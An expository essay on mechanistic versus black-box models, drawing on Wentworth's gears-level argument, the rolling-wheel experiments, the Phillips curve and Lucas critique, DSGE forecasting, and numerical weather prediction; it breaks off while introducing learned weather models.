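# Mechanistic understanding of complex systems as a cumulative investment, compared with black-box prediction

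## What a mechanistic model is, and why building one is an investment

A mechanistic model describes a system's parts and how they interact. A black-box model links inputs to outputs without describing what happens between them. A clockmaker could predict a clock's error with a mechanistic model, using the length of the pendulum and the friction in the bearings, or with a black-box model, by fitting a curve to last year's errors. Either may predict well, and most sciences and trades use both.

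A mechanistic model takes more work to build than a black-box one. Someone has to look inside the system, measure its parts and usually discard several wrong accounts of it before the model is useful, whereas fitting a curve takes little besides data. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth (2019) argued that this extra work is a capital investment, because the builder does it once and the model then makes every later task on the same system easier, even after conditions have changed. Researchers in macroeconomics, weather forecasting, neuroscience and, more recently, neural networks have all invested in this kind of understanding, and their records are the best evidence on whether he is right.

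### Two gearboxes that behave alike

In *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Contestants in a machine-learning competition receive hundreds of thousands of paired readings of crank and wheel. They fit their algorithms to 70 per cent of the readings, and the organisers test them on the other 30 per cent. The winning algorithm predicts the wheel's rotation very precisely, but it doesn't show what is inside the box. A row of three gears can turn the wheel in the same direction and at the same speed as a row of five, so no amount of crank-and-wheel data would show which one the box contains.

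He therefore defines a model as mechanistic ("gears-level" is his term) if it could correctly predict all of a system's outward behaviour and still turn out false when someone looks inside. A model that someone could learn completely from outward behaviour is not fully mechanistic. In a later discussion, Wentworth allowed that the gears may themselves be black boxes, as individual people are in most economic models, provided the model divides the system into parts.

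Wentworth gives three reasons why someone who cares only about the wheel's rotation might still want to know the gears. First, looking inside the box may immediately settle a question that a long record of outputs leaves open, and when outputs are scarce, any fact about the inside helps to test the model. Second, a model may be used on cases that differ from those it was fitted to, a problem called distribution shift. If all the readings come from people turning the crank by hand and somebody then attaches a motor, the speeds will be far outside the fitted algorithm's data, but a person who knows the gears can still work out the result. Third, the system itself may change. If the box has a switch that disconnects the gears and nobody has ever thrown it, the competition data contain no trace of it, but anyone who can see the mechanism can tell what the switch will do. His real-world example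 is the Lucas critique of 1976, which concerned a statistical relation between inflation and unemployment that failed once policy relied on it.

The motor example slightly overstates the advantage of mechanistic models. At a high enough speed the gear teeth may break, and a model that includes only the number and size of the gears will fail to predict this, as will the fitted algorithm. A mechanistic model keeps working when conditions change only if the parts it includes are still the ones that determine the outcome.

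Wentworth also concedes that black-box models can predict extremely well when data is abundant and there is no prospect of a shift or of a change to the system. His limiting case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and its fit to the data. In the long run it predicts as well as any other method, without examining the system's internals.

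Outward behaviour can also reveal something about the inside. If the wheel's position depends only on where the crank is now, and not on where it was before, the box probably contains no flywheel. With enough prior knowledge, one can infer more. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes reanalysed Wolf's record, knowing that the last cut in making a die is the hardest to get even and that the hollowed pips remove a little mass from each face. He concluded that one die was slightly short along the axis between its 3 and its 4, and that the pips had shifted its centre of mass. *Gears vs Behavior* points out that anyone who found the die could check the first conclusion with calipers. Jaynes could infer these physical properties from a list of outcomes only because he also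 knew several facts that the list did not contain.

Mechanistic models also differ in how tightly their variables constrain one another. Valentine, another LessWrong writer, offers three tests in *Gears in understanding*. If the model proved false, how much else could you infer? How incoherent is it to imagine the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value? If you forgot one variable's value, could you work it out from the rest?

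Suppose a child adds 25 and 18 and writes a small 1 above the 2 only because the teacher said so. If the sum disagrees with a count of tokens, the child can conclude only that the procedure does not work for tokens. The child can also easily imagine a world in which one does not carry the 1, and could not work out the rule again after forgetting it. Someone who knows that the 1 stands for ten can learn more from the disagreement, would find it hard to imagine such a world, and could work out the rule again. Valentine treats how tightly a model is connected as a matter of degree, separate from accuracy. A tightly connected model can be quite wrong, but its failure will then be informative. These tests also differ from Wentworth's definition, since ordinary addition passes them easily even though it has no black box to open.

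### A wheel on a ramp

A wheel that rolls down a ramp without slipping is simple enough to take apart completely. Gravity pulls it along the slope with a force m g sin(angle), where m is the wheel's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Friction at the point of contact, f, holds the wheel back and at the same time makes it turn. How strongly the wheel resists turning depends on its moment of inertia, I, which is the sum over every bit of mass of that mass times the square of its distance from the axis. If r is the radius on which the wheel rolls and a its acceleration, the two equations of motion are

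m g sin(angle) − f = m a  and  f r = I a / r.

Eliminating f gives

a = g sin(angle) / (1 + I/(m r²)).

The build of a balanced wheel affects its acceleration down a ramp only through the ratio I/(m r²), which is 1 for a thin hoop and 0.5 for a solid disc. A wheel with a ratio of 0.8 accelerates at g sin(angle) divided by 1.8, and a wheel with a ratio of 0.4 at g sin(angle) divided by 1.4. The second wheel, whose mass is nearer the axis, therefore accelerates about 29 per cent faster and covers a given distance from rest in about 12 per cent less time. On a one-metre ramp at 14 degrees, it takes 1.09 seconds, compared with 1.23 for the first wheel.

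A person without the formula could still find a fast wheel by moving the weights around and recording the times in a notebook. The notebook would be a black-box model that works well enough for that wheel on that ramp. If the ramp is made steeper, every recorded time is out of date, but someone with the formula only has to change one number. If a weight is moved to half its distance from the axis, its contribution to I falls to a quarter, and the formula gives the new time without a trial. The formula also passes Valentine's tests. Someone who forgets I can recover it from one timed descent, and it would be incoherent to suppose that the formula holds for the same wheel on the same ramp but the acceleration is different. If a measured time disagrees with the formula, there are only a few possible causes: the wheel slipped, something rubbed, or the wheel's mass was off centre.

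In April 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment testing whether people who make such a wheel faster also come to understand it. The wheel had four spokes, each with a movable weight that could sit in 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible settings. The 140 participants, recruited from universities in Lille, worked in 28 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to get the wheel down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Everyone after the first in a chain could see their predecessor's last two settings and the speeds, and in half of the chains they also received a short theory written by that predecessor. After the five attempts, each person took a test of understanding with ten pairs of wheels, choosing which wheel in each pair would arrive first or answering "no difference".

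In the chains without theories, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. The wheel was slow because it rolled on its thin axle, which makes r tiny and the ratio I/(m r²) very large. The test score went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten, and random guessing would have earned 3.3. Handing on written theories made no clear difference to speed, but it changed what people learned. The formula above leaves out the wheel's centre of mass, which also affects its speed, since a weight placed high on the downhill side gives a better start. People who inherited a theory about either moment of inertia or centre of mass did better on questions about that variable and worse on questions about the other.

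The criticism began when François Osiurak's group in Lyon noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer on the test, as one of its members recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Participants who assumed that each of the three answers would be right about equally often could have lost a third of their marks. The group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. In the results, published as *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021), understanding rose along with speed.

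A third run, in Gothenburg with 90 people, complicates the earlier findings. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) kept the original ten pairs and dropped the "no difference" answer. Scores on this test were unrelated to the speed of the wheels people built. The researchers also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. These grades rose over the first four generations, and higher grades were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants practise building wheels but are then tested on comparing them. However, each participant had read the previous participant's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories may come from copying.

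The claim that understanding did not improve in 2019 therefore rests on a poor measure. There is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that people can improve a thing without understanding it. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran two experiments with a total of 900 participants. One group adjusted a digital version of the wheel and watched it roll on screen. A second group saw four unlabelled sliders with the same payoffs. A third saw sliders whose payoffs the researchers had shuffled at random, so there was nothing to understand. Average payoffs rose in every group. In the third, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second.

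People did earn more when the task had structure they could exploit. Among those who worked with sliders, the gain was about 11 pence in the first experiment, though part of it came from luck, since people tend to begin with symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed this head start by using unequal weights and asking for the slowest wheel that would still descend. The gain shrank to about 4 pence, most of it earned in the first three generations. Seeing the digital wheel instead of sliders did not measurably increase payoffs.

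In another follow-up, *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) gave 160 people one of four theories about the wheel and gave 40 people none. After five trials, none of the 40 had worked out the correct theory, which includes both variables. Of those who received the correct theory at the start, 45 per cent still gave it at the end. But 30 per cent of those who received a misleading theory also still gave that theory at the end, although they could see the wheel's actual speed during the trials. People can pass on understanding with little effort, as a cumulative investment requires, but they can pass on mistakes in the same way.

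Wentworth used the wheel experiment as an example of black-box optimisation in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*. He says the participants had no reason to want a theory because they had only one wheel and one ramp, and he predicts that people would be more likely to acquire a theory if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels. The 2019 experiment used the same wheel and ramp for all five generations, so it did not test that prediction.

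### The investment as arithmetic

Wentworth uses a maze to introduce the claim that building a mechanistic model is an investment. People usually solve a maze by trying a path and turning back at dead ends. They can also search the plan for a long chain of connected walls with a single gap. Every route from one side of the chain to the other must pass through that gap, wherever the start and exit are. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze once, so it is worth the time only for someone who needs many routes through the same maze.

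His other examples involve more of a trade-off. A company that refinances car loans can test hundreds of advertisements against each other and keep the winners, or it can study credit records to find out who its customers are. Testing is cheaper, and the company can use the results at once. But testing covers only the ideas somebody thought to test, and the company has to start again when it moves to a new advertising channel. What it has learned from credit records about how borrowers behave will probably still be true after the move.

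Manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows the drawbacks of both black-box and mechanistic knowledge. Indigenous South Americans had long used laborious processing steps that removed the poison, without knowing why the steps were necessary. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the steps, and people there fell ill. The chemistry came late and took great effort to work out. But people who know it can test a new cooking method, check a particular dish or breed a safer plant, none of which was possible with the tradition alone. Wentworth takes the story as an argument for learning the chemistry, and also as a warning against discarding black-box knowledge just because nobody can explain it.

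A few symbols make the claim easier to examine. Suppose that understanding a system costs F up front and succeeds with probability q. Each of n later tasks then costs m with the understanding and b without it. The investment pays, on average, if

q n (b − m) > F.

With F = 100 days, b = 12 days, m = 2 days and q = 0.5, n must exceed 20. These figures are hypothetical.

Systems also have successors: next year's economy, next year's neural network. Carry-over is the share of what people learned about one system that still holds for the next. If that share is s, then s² holds for the one after, and so on, and the savings over a long line of systems add up to n (b − m)(1 + s + s² + …), which equals n (b − m)/(1 − s). The condition becomes

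q n (b − m)/(1 − s) > F.

With s = 0.5, n must exceed 10 per system. If the line stops after one successor, the factor is 1.5 instead of 2, and n must exceed 13.

| Change to the example (F = 100, b = 12, m = 2, q = 0.5, s = 0) | n must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Understanding is a long shot: q = 0.1 | 100 |
| The black-box method is cheap: b = 4 | 100 |
| Half carries over: s = 0.5 | 10 per system |
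| Nine tenths carry over: s = 0.9 | 2 per system |

Wentworth writes that knowledge of a system's gears "yields dividends forever", which amounts to putting s close to 1. At s = 1 the left-hand side has no limit, so any investment is eventually recovered. Most disagreements about particular cases are about s and b. A field has a low s if what it studies changes completely every few years, and easy, accurate black-box prediction shrinks b − m. Only tasks that remain after the system is understood count towards n, so n is zero if the system goes out of use first. Wentworth recognises that the answer depends on the investor. He says that a start-up with six months of money left should take the quick gains, and that a thousand-year-old vampire should want only understanding.

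### Objections

In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk to the LessWrong community, mr-hire doubts that such models are always worth building. He builds deep models of his own field and of the problems he most needs to solve, and thinks the effort is wasted nearly everywhere else. For other subjects, he thinks it is enough to know what kind of problem a model takes in and what kind of solution it produces. Someone who recognises that a problem calls for game theory can look up the details or hire a game theorist. He estimates that this gives 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the effort.

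The percentages are a rule of thumb that nobody has measured, but they make a large difference in the illustration above. At q = 0.5, a shallow understanding that takes 20 days to acquire and saves 8 days per task recovers that time after 5 tasks. The remaining 80 days of study save only 2 more days per task, so recovering them takes 80 tasks.

Ben Pace replied that deep models take less effort to learn with practice, which amounts to claiming that F falls for each further system. A firefighter would need years to become a physicist, he said, but a physicist who turned to biology might do good work fairly soon. Phil Hazelden doubted that you can tell whether a model suits a problem from inputs and outputs alone, since that often takes some knowledge of the inside. mr-hire conceded some ground to both and said he had been playing devil's advocate. When Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, asked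 what experiment would decide the matter, mr-hire suggested watching how good problem-solvers work, and the exchange ended without data on either side. It also concerned people learning models that others had already built, and when nobody understands a system yet, there is no one to hire who already has such a model.

In another objection to Wentworth's argument, a commenter suggested that general black-box heuristics are investments too. For example, a few standard games like the prisoner's dilemma poorly describe what motivates the people in any particular dispute, but they are useful in many disputes. Wentworth replied that game theory counts as a mechanistic model, though a crude one, because it has parts, namely the players. He also distinguished methods from models. Learning how to run comparative tests of advertisements is a lasting investment because the method works on almost anything,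 but the result of any one test quickly loses its value, and the tester has to start from nothing with each new system.

The distinction between method and model is sound, so skill with black-box methods lowers b in every case. The remark about game theory is more troubling, because if any division into parts makes a model mechanistic, the investment claim becomes easy to defend but less informative. Some black-box models can also be reused. Engineers now routinely train one large neural network at great expense and adapt it to many tasks, which is a capital investment by any ordinary standard.

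The statistician Leo Breiman drew a related distinction earlier, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He contrasted statisticians who assume that a particular random process generated their data, and estimate its parameters, with those who treat the process as unknown and judge an algorithm by how accurately it predicts new cases. Breiman favored the second approach. He warned that conclusions drawn from an assumed process are about that process, and may be wrong about nature if the process is a poor fit. His distinction differs from Wentworth's because it groups regression equations with the assumed processes, even though their coefficients may not correspond to anything inside the system.

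Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) separates testing a causal theory from forecasting new observations, and shows why the best model for one purpose may be wrong for the other. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of unavoidable noise, the square of the model's bias, and the variance from estimating the model on limited data. Explanation requires low bias, but a forecaster can accept more bias if that lowers the total error. When data are few or noisy, a model that leaves out real causes can therefore forecast better than the true one. So good prediction is weak evidence that a model has the mechanism right, and poor prediction does not show that it has the mechanism wrong.

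### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance an encoded text into a probability for each possible next word. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each using the results of earlier ones. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training usually starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a vast number of times, so no programmer writes the rules that result. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

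Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and keeps a list of activations for each one. Its layers contain two kinds of components. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The other components work on each position separately.

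Anyone with the file for such a network can read every weight, record every activation and change any of them with almost no effort, so Wentworth's closed box describes it poorly. But the numbers have no labels. Researchers who want a mechanistic model look for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase. They often test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing a part by setting its activation to zero, or replacing the activation with its average over many inputs, and observing how the output changes. Using the average is often safer, because an activation of zero may never have occurred in training, and researchers may then learn little from the resulting damage about what the part normally does.

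## Inflation and unemployment: a relation that broke when policy relied on it

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Their evidence was a statistical relation that had held in Britain, with some gaps, for almost a century. The relation broke down in the 1970s, and the argument about the cause changed how central banks build their models of the economy.

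### The curve and the menu

The relation takes its name from A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, compared yearly changes in British wage rates with the unemployment rate from 1861 to 1957. He reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, while workers resist wage cuts even when many are, so the relation should be a curve and not a straight line. To fit it, he used only the years up to 1913. He sorted them into six groups by unemployment, averaged each group and drew this curve through the averages:

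wage growth = 9.638 u^(−1.394) − 0.900,

where u is the unemployment rate and both rates are in per cent. On this curve wages stay level when unemployment is about 5.5 per cent. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, wages can grow by 2 per cent without pushing prices up, and that requires unemployment of a little under 2.5 per cent.

The curve then did well on years that Phillips had not used to fit it, some of them forty years and two world wars later. Few fitted curves in economics have held for that long. Unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent from 1925 to 1929, for which the formula gives a wage fall of 0.56 per cent a year, and the actual fall was 0.60 per cent. In each year from 1953 to 1957 the formula came within 0.2 percentage points of actual wage growth, once Phillips related wages to unemployment seven months earlier. He chose that lag after looking at the data, so the test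 was not entirely independent.

Phillips considered whether rising prices push up wages, but set the idea aside for most years. If competition for workers raises wages by 3 per cent and productivity grows by 2 per cent, prices rise by about 1 per cent. A cost-of-living increase to match is then just part of the wage rise that would have happened anyway. By his calculation, import prices had to rise by more than about 13 per cent a year before such increases made a difference. This reasoning covers compensation for past price rises, but not what happens when employers and workers expect prices to keep rising and build that into the wages they agree. Between 1861 and 1913 they had little reason to expect this, because Britain was on the gold standard and prices had no lasting upward trend.

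*Gears vs Behavior* treats the curve as a statistical relation without a mechanism, which is a little unfair to Phillips. He had in mind a mechanism in which employers compete for workers, but it left out a factor that later became important.

Other economists turned the wage curve into a price curve by assuming that firms add a fixed markup to their wage costs. According to Humphrey's (1986) history of the curve, many of them came to see it as a lasting menu of combinations of inflation and unemployment. Phillips had called his conclusions tentative.

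### The term that the regression hid

In 1968 two American economists, Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman, separately published arguments that the menu would not last. Workers and employers care about what a wage will buy. If all wages and prices rise by 5 per cent a year and everyone expects them to, nobody has a reason to hire more people than they would at zero inflation. Permanent inflation should therefore leave average unemployment where it was, at what economists came to call the natural rate. One equation expresses the argument:

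inflation = expected inflation − a(u − u*).

Here u* is the natural rate, and a is the number of points by which inflation rises when unemployment is one point lower. Suppose that a is 0.5, u* is 5 per cent, and people expect inflation of 2 per cent year after year. The equation becomes

inflation = 2 − 0.5(u − 5) = 4.5 − 0.5u.

An economist who fits a straight line to data from those years will find an intercept of 4.5 and a slope of −0.5. The line is correct for those years, and it predicts that a government can hold unemployment at 4 per cent by accepting steady inflation of 2.5 per cent. But 2 of the 4.5 points in the intercept are expected inflation, which the regression included in the constant because it did not change in those years.

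If the government holds unemployment at 4 per cent and people begin to expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, inflation rises by half a percentage point every year.

| Year | Unemployment | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
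| 11 | 6% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

The regression predicts inflation exactly in the first year but is 4.5 percentage points too low by the tenth. In year 11 the government lets unemployment rise to 6 per cent, but inflation is still 6.5 per cent, far from the fitted line. More data from the calm years would not have helped. Adding last year's inflation to the regression would have shown no effect, because people in the calm years expected 2 per cent regardless of the previous year's figure.

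Something similar happened in the 1970s, when several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, known as stagflation. In the United States in 1975, unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent and consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent. Phelps and Friedman had published their warnings before this. Economists still dispute how much of the stagflation came from changed expectations. Many Keynesian economists, who had built the large forecasting models of the time, looked for shifts in people's behaviour after policy changes and concluded that stagflation mostly had other causes. The oil-price rise of 1973–74 is the obvious candidate. The equation shows how the curve could fail, but it doesn't prove that changed expectations were the only cause.

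### Lucas's argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the Chicago economist Robert Lucas extended the warning about the Phillips curve into an objection to a whole way of evaluating policy. As he described it, economists wrote equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, estimated the parameters from past data, and then used the equations to predict the effects of a different policy. They had even tested the Phelps–Friedman hypothesis this way, and had rejected it in most of the major models.

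The procedure works only if the parameters stay the same when policy changes. But the parameters summarise what households and firms decide to do, and their best decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the decisions, so parameters estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Better estimation cannot solve this problem, because even an economist who knew the old parameters exactly would face it. How much the parameters change varies from case to case.

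In Lucas's version of the Phillips curve, policy can change the slope as well as the intercept. A seller sees the price of her product rise but can't tell whether buyers want more of it or all prices are going up. If the general price level has been steady, she takes the rise as good news and produces more, and if it has been erratic she largely ignores it. Her response is proportional to

θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²),

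where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is 0.5. If a more erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to 0.25, and the same surprise in prices raises output by only half as much as before.

Lucas's investment example shows how large the errors can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of tax credits on firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms expected each credit to be permanent. A firm that expects a credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is off for five years on average, and then on for one, would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the Hall–Jorgenson method implied. This figure assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic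 delay to reduce it somewhat.

Lucas accepted that the existing models forecast well over short periods. He attributed this partly to their users, who shifted an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors all ran in the same direction. This adjustment keeps forecasts accurate while the parameters drift slowly, but it can't predict how a new policy will change them. He also argued that no model, however it is built, can forecast the effects of arbitrary and unannounced policy changes, because people respond predictably only to policies they understand.

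### Are the deeper parameters stable?

Economists responded by building models from the decisions of households and firms. Central banks most commonly use the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In a standard version, which Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007, households choose how much to work, consume and invest, firms set prices, and a central bank sets the interest rate by a rule. Economists estimate 36 of the model's parameters from seven series of American data. They can then change the central bank's rule while holding fixed the parameters that describe tastes, technology and price-setting. This answers Lucas's objection only if those parameters stay fixed when the actual rule changes.

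Some evidence supports the assumption. Friedman argued in 1957 that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run and largely disregard temporary ups and downs. If so, groups whose incomes fluctuate a lot should adjust their spending less when this year's income changes, even if everyone has the same tastes. Comparisons between groups showed this pattern, and Lucas considered them the most striking confirmation of the theory, though he noted that anomalies kept appearing.

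The Smets–Wouters model assumes that a fixed share of firms can reconsider their prices each quarter. But a shop that reprints its price list once a year when inflation is 2 per cent will probably do so more often at 10 per cent, so the share depends on inflation, and therefore on policy. Experience after 2021 supports this. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025) examines errors in euro-area forecasts and concludes that models need to let the pass-through of costs into prices vary with circumstances.

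The assumptions about expectations have also had to be revised. When the Federal Reserve adopted a new inflation strategy in 2020, economists at its New York branch could replace the policy rule in their DSGE model without changing the rest, as such models are designed to allow. But the model's households and firms would have reacted to the new rule too early and too strongly, so the team assumed that they took it into account only gradually (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2024, *The New York Fed DSGE Model*).

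A model that treats each new policy rule as a complete surprise that then lasts forever also has a logical problem, because if a government can change its rule, sensible people will try to predict the change. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's objection applies to his own remedy. A DSGE model is probably safer than the old Phillips curve for judging a new policy because it includes expectations explicitly, but it can still fail in the same kind of way.

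### The forecasting record

If these models better describe how the economy works, they might also forecast it better. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) tested the Smets–Wouters model on 104 forecast dates between 1992 and 2004, using only the data available on each date. It compared the model's forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff and those of a Bayesian vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of the seven series from the last four quarters of all seven. The Smets–Wouters model had the smallest typical error for inflation and growth, except that the staff forecast inflation more accurately over very short horizons.

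The DSGE model did better than its two rivals, but all three forecast very poorly. Beyond the current quarter, the DSGE forecasts captured at most 2 per cent of the variation in inflation, and neither rival captured more than 8 per cent. For growth, the DSGE model's share was below 10 per cent at every horizon. Forecasting the period's average inflation every time would have worked about as well as any of the three, and often better, though nobody could have known that average in advance.

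Edge and Gürkaynak argue that poor inflation forecasts are not evidence against the DSGE model. If a central bank foresees inflation and raises interest rates in time, it prevents that inflation, and the remaining movements are ones nobody foresaw. Even a correct model of an economy with a vigilant central bank should therefore forecast inflation badly. Edge and Gürkaynak concede that a crude model in which inflation is a constant plus random noise also implies poor forecasts, so the forecasting record doesn't support the DSGE model either.

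*Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi, 2013) later compared the same model with several statistical ones and found no single best method. *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions in the US and the euro area* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel) compared 11 DSGE models with two Bayesian vector autoregressions. Simple models did well over short horizons and in stable periods, while DSGE models with more detailed financial or labour markets improved forecasts in recessions. The vector autoregressions predicted interest rates best. Additions to the models for Covid improved forecasts only temporarily.

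The inflation after 2021 was a harsher test because there was much more change to forecast. The New York Fed's model had produced forecasts for the Federal Reserve's policy meetings since 2011, so nobody could have tuned them with hindsight. Del Negro and colleagues compared these with surveys of professional forecasters, who use judgement as well as models and had somewhat later data. Before Covid, the model was about as accurate as the forecasters on growth and slightly worse on inflation. Afterwards, the gap on inflation grew much wider. In December 2021 the model attributed almost all of the surge to temporary increases in firms' costs and predicted that the effect would fade at its usual historical pace. In June 2022 it predicted a fall in economic activity that did not happen.

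Some of these errors come from events outside the model rather than from faults in its mechanism. By the end of 2022, inflation projections for the euro area were off by 8 percentage points, and Angelini and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the error to unexpected jumps in energy and food prices. Even a perfect model of how energy costs affect consumer prices would have needed Russia's coming invasion of Ukraine as an input. But their model's mechanism was also at fault, because it underestimated how strongly wages and prices push each other up.

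Del Negro and colleagues doubt that anyone should trust a model that forecasts poorly to answer questions about hypothetical policies. Edge and Gürkaynak's defence is convincing for the calm years they studied, when all methods forecast poorly. It is much weaker after 2021, when professional forecasters did clearly better than the New York model on the variable that mattered most.

The theory that would have kept policymakers from treating the Phillips curve as a menu took little work to develop. Phelps and Friedman supplied the missing term within ten years of Phillips's paper, and it fits on one line. The detailed models took roughly four more decades to reach their standard form, and they have made routine forecasts little more accurate. They are mainly useful for questions about new policies, which arise far less often than forecasts but can do far more harm when answered wrongly. A forecasting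 contest can miss this benefit. In the worked example, the full equation and the fitted line give identical forecasts while people expect 2 per cent inflation.

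## Weather forecasting: physical models and the learned models trained on their output

The physics of the atmosphere is the same every year, and the weather does not react to forecasts, whereas households and firms change their behaviour when policy changes. A mechanistic model of the weather should therefore stay useful for longer than a model of the economy. For decades physical models gave the best forecasts, but since 2022 neural networks have outperformed them on most standard measures. These networks were trained mainly on data that physical models had helped to produce.

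### How a physical forecast works

Around 1900 Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that meteorologists could use the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*). Only a few laws are needed. They state that the air's mass stays constant, and they describe how pressure differences, gravity, friction and the Earth's rotation accelerate the air, how heating and compression change its temperature, and how its pressure, density and temperature vary together. Moisture also matters, because water releases heat when it condenses and absorbs heat when it evaporates.

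Nobody can solve these equations exactly. A computer divides the atmosphere into a grid, calculates how the air in each cell will change over the next few minutes based on that cell and its neighbours, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. By 2015 a global forecast involved about half a billion grid points at every step.

Some important processes are smaller than a grid cell, such as the column of rising air in a thunderstorm. Modellers estimate their average effect on the cell with a formula, called a parameterisation, that uses the cell's temperature, moisture and wind. The formulas for radiation follow the physics closely, but those for thunderstorms are cruder and depend on the size of the grid cells. The model is still mechanistic in Wentworth's sense, although some of its gears are approximations.

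A forecast also needs a starting point. Observations are patchy and contain errors, so forecasters combine them with the model's own most recent forecast, a step they call data assimilation. For a single temperature, if the two errors are independent, the best combination is

analysis = forecast + K (observation − forecast), with K = σf²/(σf² + σo²),

where σf is the typical error of the forecast and σo that of the observation. Suppose the model forecast 20 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22 with a typical error of 2. Then K is 0.2 and the analysis is 20.4 degrees. Its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source.

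To estimate the starting state of the whole atmosphere at once, many forecasting centres use four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). This method searches for a starting state that doesn't depart too far from the previous forecast and from which the model, run for several hours, matches all the observations from those hours as closely as possible. Because the model's equations link the variables, a satellite's measurement of radiation can correct the estimated wind. The resulting analysis is a complete map of the atmosphere, though much of it is the model's estimate where observations are scarce.

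Even a good analysis contains small errors that grow as the forecast runs, an effect Edward Lorenz made the basis of chaos theory. Forecasting centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and use its spread to judge how much to trust the result.

### A day per decade

In the decades before 2015, forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of range every ten years, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Bauer and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better parameterisations, ensembles and starting states, all of which needed faster computers. Satellite data helped most in the Southern Hemisphere, where forecasts had long been less accurate. Forecasts for the two hemispheres became equally accurate after 1999, once centres could use satellite data properly through variational assimilation.

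The investment produced results slowly. The first computer forecasts, at Princeton in 1950, were of weather that had already happened. Real-time forecasts began in Stockholm in 1954, and computers could not handle the full equations until the 1970s. 4D-Var took more than ten years to develop. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose physical model is the usual benchmark, introduced it in 1997, and the UK Met Office followed in 2004. But very little of this work went out of date, because a better cloud formula or a new satellite improved the existing model without replacing the rest of it.

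The physical model also helps researchers find out why a forecast failed. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Researchers traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical eastern Pacific, where few instruments measure the wind. They reran the forecast while keeping that region close to the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere's actual state, and the error over Europe fell by about half. This intervention on one part of the model showed where more observations would help.

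### Networks that learn from reanalysis

A learned weather model contains none of these equations. It is usually trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by running data assimilation over old observations. The standard one is ECMWF's ERA5, which covers every hour since 1940 on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 kilometres at the equator (*Apeliotes*, 2026).

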